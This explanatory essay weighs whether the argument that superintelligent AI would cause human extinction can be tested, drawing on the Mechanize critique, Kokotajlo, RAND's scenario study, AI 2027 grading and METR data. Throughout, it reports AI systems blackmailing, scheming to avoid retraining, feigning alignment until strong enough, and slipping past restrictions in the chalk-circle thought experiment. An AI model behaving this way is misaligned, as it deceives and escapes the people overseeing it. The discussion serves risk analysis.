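One participant who had grown more pessimistic listed some observations, mostly about other researchers, whose plans for making AI safe kept having visible flaws and who didn't seem to learn from those flaws. The participant therefore predicted that the field would continue to lack a clear theory of alignment. Anyone can check that prediction, but it is about whether people can give an AI the right goals, not whether an AI with the wrong goals could kill everyone.

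### What the Mechanize essay attacks

Barnett repeated the demand in November 2025 with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, his co-founders at the AI company Mechanize. Their essay, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, is mainly about the theory that training gives AIs alien motives, not the failure to name a method of killing.

Yudkowsky and Soares cite six kinds of bad behaviour by existing AIs as signs of alien drives. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail, and Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail and antisemitism are thoroughly human, so the list better fits a theory that AIs have human drives. They add that millions of people use AIs every day in situations that never came up in training, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everybody.

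These are reasonable arguments against a theory, but they don't fit the essay's title, because evidence can't count against an unfalsifiable theory. If the six behaviours support the opposite conclusion, and the lack of plotting counts against Yudkowsky and Soares, then their theory makes predictions about present AIs and the evidence so far is against it. The essay's better criticism is that whenever new evidence seemed to challenge Yudkowsky and Soares, they said their theory had been compatible with it all along.

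A LessWrong user called S.K. answered the essay almost line by line. S.K. thought that some of the behaviour was alien, such as the spiral-obsessed persona that OpenAI's GPT-4o developed, which told users to post messages about it on Reddit. S.K. also doubted that human drives would be very reassuring, since the Germans who supported the Nazis had them too. S.K. argued that AIs haven't plotted to kill everyone because no present AI could take over the world or survive without people, so it would gain nothing by trying.

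It is plausible that AIs with hostile goals would behave well until they could win, but this makes the theory harder to test. Good behaviour today would be weak evidence of good goals, and the decisive evidence would come too late to use. Barnett and colleagues think there are many levels of power between being powerless and being able to take over. Microsoft, for instance, would be hard to shut down but couldn't wipe out humanity. They expect AIs to pass through these intermediate levels, and people to notice and correct problems along the way. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AIs to captive dragons, which would roast their owners once fully grown, however slowly they grew.

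The claim that a superintelligence could find some way to kill everyone should also yield predictions about earlier systems. If a superintelligence could kill everyone and carry on without them, somewhat weaker AIs should be able to do part of what that takes. They might keep a data centre running without human staff, or win people's help for a project while hiding its purpose. Without describing any weapon, a proponent can say roughly how capable an AI would have to be to do each of these. If AIs passed that level and still couldn't do them, the proponent would have overestimated what intelligence can achieve in the physical world.

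The essay's evidence, a chatbot's friendliness, has no bearing on whether a superintelligence would have the means to kill people.

### Falsifiable compared with what?

Daniel Kokotajlo thinks MIRI's critics misuse the idea of falsifiability. He argues that nobody can call a theory unfalsifiable in isolation, and that critics can only say it makes the same predictions as a rival, which makes the rival just as unfalsifiable.

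He explained this with a cartoon dog sitting in a burning room. People who say the fire will kill the dog also predict that the room will get hotter and brighter. Someone who expects the fire to go out disagrees, so they can wait and see who is right about the room. But someone who expects the fire to grow and the dog to survive anyway makes the same predictions about the room as the people who expect the dog to die, so no observation will show which of them is right until near the end.

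Kokotajlo thinks this has happened with AI. MIRI expected powerful AI when most people thought it impossible or very distant, and events have favoured MIRI on that point. Many of today's critics also expect powerful AI but think people will survive it. Both sides expect much the same events until it is nearly too late, so he considers the lack of a test unfortunate for humanity but no reason to think either theory false. He is frustrated that people who wrongly doubted that powerful AI was coming now dismiss the rest of MIRI's prediction as unfalsifiable. His complaint is fair against anyone who did both, but Barnett already expects people to hand more and more control to AIs.

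Another participant objected that falsifiability is not symmetrical. If Jesus returned tomorrow, that would refute the statement that he will never return, but no uneventful day can refute the statement that he will. Kokotajlo answered that each uneventful day is slight evidence against the return. Someone who gives the return a 10% chance, spread evenly over the next thousand years, should lower that to about 9% after a hundred years without it.

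The objector and Kokotajlo used "unfalsifiable" in different senses. The objector was asking, as Popper did, whether an observation could contradict a statement. The two statements do differ in that sense, because an observation could contradict only the claim that AI will never kill everyone, though nobody would be left to make it. Kokotajlo was asking whether evidence could move belief from one statement to the other.

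Kokotajlo doesn't think any of this excuses people from making predictions. Fortune-tellers and pundits avoid predicting anything their listeners wouldn't already expect, and he would trust a forecaster less for doing the same. He thought MIRI did better in this respect than the average intellectual but worse than some others who work on AI risk, and that he and Barnett both had more concrete records than Yudkowsky.

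Barnett said he wouldn't call Kokotajlo's views unfalsifiable, because Kokotajlo had often made detailed predictions about the next several years. Yet Kokotajlo describes his views as similar to MIRI's but less extreme. He puts the chance of literal extinction below 50% and the chance of something comparably bad above 50%. Forecasters need to estimate these outcomes separately for anyone to score their forecasts, because some people who estimate the chance of "doom" mean literal extinction and others include lesser disasters, as Axios notes.

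Another commenter in the discussion looked for predictions in MIRI's first blog post, from 2007, and found several, including that an AI can earn money and be charismatic. The commenter thought the predictions had aged well but had never been falsifiable, since an AI without charisma wouldn't show that no AI could be charismatic.

### When missing evidence counts

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog estimated the risk at 2.6%. In his reply, Harms wrote that inconclusive evidence is "a problem with your body of evidence, not the ideas themselves".

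In the discussion that followed, he imagined someone who makes a wild claim before telescopes existed and supports it with a convoluted argument that doesn't work. A listener who gave the claim a 1% chance beforehand should still give it about 1%. That probability is low because the claim seemed unlikely to begin with, not because the speaker had no proof. A lack of evidence counts against a claim only if people would expect to have that evidence if the claim were true.

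Someone answered that a whole book is different. If a leading expert collects the best arguments for a claim and a reader is still unconvinced, the reader has learned something. This is right and follows from Harms's own rule, because a good author is more likely to find convincing arguments for a true claim than for a false one. Suppose the author would convince a particular reader 30% of the time if the claim were true and 5% of the time if it were false. If that reader gave the claim a 40% probability before reading the book and finishes it unconvinced, they should lower that probability to about 33%.

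The lack of a published, workable method of killing counts against the extinction argument only to the extent that we would expect someone to have published one by now if the argument were sound. Proponents don't expect this, because they think the best methods are beyond human understanding and that people who found a lesser one should keep quiet. If they are right, the lack of a published method barely counts against them. But this gives someone who already thought the claim unlikely no reason to change their mind.

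Harms applies his rule less consistently to motives. He treats it as a warning sign when an AI has given itself more time to work or schemed to avoid retraining. But he also says he wouldn't believe today's models were aligned even if nobody had seen such behavior, because human values are too complex and fragile. He may be right to remain unconvinced, but if scheming should make people more worried, a long series of careful tests that found none should make them at least slightly less worried.

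He makes one prediction about motives that people can check. He expects AIs' first unprompted thoughts of taking over to sound benevolent, such as a wish to reach more people in order to help them.

Evidence about methods also matters less to some critics than the argument over methods suggests. Bentham's Bulldog reached 2.6% by multiplying five probabilities:

| What has to happen, given the rows above | Probability |
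|---|---|
| People build AIs that could decide to seize power | 90% |
| Ordinary training fails to align them | 30% |
| Better alignment methods fail too | 30% |
| People don't catch the AIs misbehaving and shut them down for good | 40% |
| The AIs are able to defeat humanity | 80% |

The missing method affects only the last row. If a proponent proved that a superintelligence would find a way to win, the 80% would become 100% and the total would rise from 2.6% to 3.2%, whereas proof that no AI could defeat humanity would reduce the total to zero. Harms thinks the calculation is misleading, because people can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough stages and giving each a middling probability. Even so, it shows that someone can disagree strongly with MIRI while mostly accepting that a superintelligence would win.

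### RAND's attempt to refute its own hypothesis

Michael Vermeer's team at RAND tried to test the third step by looking for evidence against their own hypothesis, that nobody can describe a conclusive extinction scenario. They examined nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate heating of the planet, and asked what an AI would have to do in each case and what would stand in its way. Vermeer explains in Scientific American that they were interested only in scenarios in which every human died, not in a global catastrophe or the collapse of society that left survivors.

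The RAND researchers reached a different verdict on each threat. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the full study, in which they found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even the worst fires would put less ash into the air than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. They couldn't determine whether extinction by disease was likely, but they couldn't rule it out. The main obstacle to it was that some communities would isolate themselves. They called deliberate heating of the planet "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", though they were unsure how an AI would be instrumental in it.

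These findings don't give either side much support. The team started out sceptical but could dismiss only one of the three threats. However, they didn't show that an AI could carry out either of the other two, and people might manage the threat that came closest to refuting the team's hypothesis even without AI.

The researchers also acknowledged that an attacker might combine methods. No single method would then have to kill nearly everyone, and the survivors of a collapse would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. Assessing each threat separately could therefore make extinction look harder than it is.

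RAND concluded that extinction wasn't plausible in any of its three scenarios unless someone was deliberately seeking it. This seems to conflict with MIRI's picture of an AI that has nothing against people but makes the planet uninhabitable with the waste heat of its industry. Both could be right, because runaway industry wasn't one of the threats RAND examined. But if MIRI is right, the first of RAND's four requirements, an objective to cause extinction, isn't necessary for every route to extinction.

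Even without knowing which weapon an AI might use, people can measure its progress towards RAND's other three requirements, such as operating without human support. The RAND team thought, for example, that an AI would need human helpers or generally capable robots to spread a disease, and that today's infrastructure would almost certainly shut down if enough people died. If capable robots became common and could maintain power stations, this dependence on people would largely disappear.

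The blogger Bentham's Bulldog argued that a superintelligence might be unable to kill everyone, either because it would need experiments that it couldn't conceal or because no cheap technology could do it. Harms answered that an AI wouldn't need exotic technology, because it could use robots with guns. If Harms is right, the number and abilities of the world's robots are better evidence about the third step than the state of nanotechnology.

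The Existential Risk Observatory complained that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods. It also thought RAND had set the wrong standard, because conquerors seldom need to kill everyone to take control. When German bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam in 1940, the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. This is good evidence that a population can give up after losing very few people. But the Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded, and the example doesn't show how an AI would get into that position.

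A commenter replied that the obvious first step was to name a method that RAND had missed. The Observatory had not named one, and had admitted that calculations could do little to prove or disprove its own scenario. It called this an "inherently frustrating property" of the risk, because so much depends on whether a person finds a particular scenario plausible.

### What a useful model would need

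Kovarik and colleagues describe conditions that a mathematical model would have to meet to settle the question, an approach that might seem safer than an experiment. They illustrate these conditions with examples of models that fail them.

Human concerns can't be basic building blocks of the model. If the AI has one button marked "help" and another marked "harm", the model leaves out the difficulty of specifying what people care about. A virtual conference centre full of fixed objects fails because the AI can't take anything apart. A boat-racing game fails because a crash can't stand for human extinction, even if a player imagines that the captain dies.

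To illustrate how an AI might get around restrictions, Kovarik and colleagues imagine a powerful robot whose makers draw a chalk circle around it and tell it to stay inside. The robot might persuade a person to act for it, build a second robot that nobody has told to stay put, rub out the chalk, or do something its makers never thought of. A model needs to allow at least one of these possibilities but doesn't have to assume that the robot succeeds, so a model that meets the conditions could still show that people survive.

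Another condition is that the modellers at least tried to represent the real thing. The rules of chess are an excellent model of chess, but Kovarik and colleagues say the rules wouldn't work as a metaphor for a war between two medieval kingdoms. By that standard, Stockfish's victories can illustrate what the extinction argument means but can't test it.

Each condition also makes a model harder to solve, so Kovarik and colleagues suspect that current science may be unable to detect the risk, if it exists. Experts can prove that a strategy is nearly the best possible in some versions of poker, but not in anything like the real world. A model too complicated to solve could still be useful, since researchers could run experiments inside it.

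The hypothesis is about what happens when an AI pursues a goal with unlimited power, and Kovarik and colleagues take no position on whether anyone could build such an AI. A critic could therefore accept even a complete proof of the hypothesis and still argue that real AIs would fall well short of what it assumes.

### AI 2027 as a dated forecast

Some proponents have made forecasts that people can score without a model. In April 2025 Kokotajlo and several others published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might progress from 2025 to the end of 2027. In one branch, as S.K. describes it, an AI pretends to be aligned until it is ready to confront humanity.

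In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's first year with what happened. They found that measurable progress had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace and that most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule. In a preliminary update in July 2026, they raised the figure to about 75%.

The score depends on how they average. The 65% comes from combining categories of predictions. Across the individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median 84%, but they considered that a worse measure. They also graded their own predictions, though they reported that those predictions had been too fast.

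In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the predicted pace, that would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in computing power and in the number of human researchers to delay it further, not counting the help that AI gives to AI research.

This is the kind of prediction Barnett asked for, and anyone can see that part of it has turned out wrong. But the predictions Lifland and Kokotajlo have graded so far concern how fast AI is improving. Someone who expected the same progress and a good outcome would have scored just as well, so by Kokotajlo's own account of falsifiability, the results can't show who is right about the outcome. If superintelligence hasn't arrived by 2035, the scenario's dates will have been badly wrong, but the claim about what a superintelligence would do won't have been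 tested.

### What recent measurements bear on

Most forecasts of AI progress were too slow, though *AI 2027* was too fast. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months. The general public and superforecasters, the people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd. Leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic. Developments they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

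METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures part of this progress with "time horizons". A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human.

METR's results bear on the first step, whether anyone will build a superintelligence. Rapid growth in time horizons is a serious problem for a critic who is calm mainly because they think such an AI is centuries away. The results are much weaker evidence about the third step, because METR's tasks are largely software tasks, and an AI can try a piece of code thousands of times in an afternoon, which it can't do with a power station. A critic who thinks slow experiments and dependence on people would hold a superintelligence back can accept all of METR's figures.

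*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted biology tasks in a physical laboratory, some with help from AI models. The help made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks.

People on both sides could misuse this result. The trial tested whether AI models from mid-2025 could help beginners, and models have improved a great deal since. It may also have been too small to detect a small benefit. Most importantly, it tested the danger that people will misuse AI, not the danger that a misaligned superintelligence will act for itself, which it might do by hiring experienced biologists or operating robots. The trial gives critics modest evidence that good advice doesn't automatically become practical skill, but a later trial in which AI helped novices a great deal would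 also be weak evidence about whether a superintelligence could kill everyone.

### Observations to look for

An observation counts as a test only if it could change belief in either direction, so the table gives the effect of making each observation and the effect of looking for it carefully without success. As with failed searches for a route, the size of the second effect depends on how likely people were to find what they were looking for. "Up" means that the step in question becomes more probable. Evidence about the first step makes superintelligence seem nearer or further away, but doesn't change the chance that everyone would die if someone built it.

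| Possible observation | Step it bears on | Effect if people observe it | Effect if they look and don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI time horizons keep growing quickly, on physical work as well as software | Someone builds a superintelligence | Up | Down |
| AIs that can't tell they are in a test try to gain power or avoid shutdown | Its goals conflict with human survival | Up | Down, and further if the AIs are very capable |
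| Dangerous behaviour returns after developers train AIs to stop it | Its goals conflict with human survival | Up | Down slightly, since the AIs may only be hiding it |
| AIs and robots run a data centre and its power supply for a year without human help | It has a route to killing everyone | Up, because many routes need this | Down slightly now, but a lot if AIs far better than human engineers still can't do it |
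| Independent experts examine a complete route in private and judge it workable | It has a route to killing everyone | Up a lot | Down slightly |
| Scientists find a general limit that would defeat every route | It has a route to killing everyone | Down to almost nothing | Up very slightly |
| People catch an AI trying to take over, and stop it | Its goals, and whether it has a route | Up for hostile goals; down slightly for a route, since a stronger AI might succeed | Down slightly for hostile goals, since an AI might be waiting; almost no change for a route |
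| A new trial finds that AI helps novices a great deal with laboratory work | None directly, because it concerns misuse by people | Almost no change | Almost no change |
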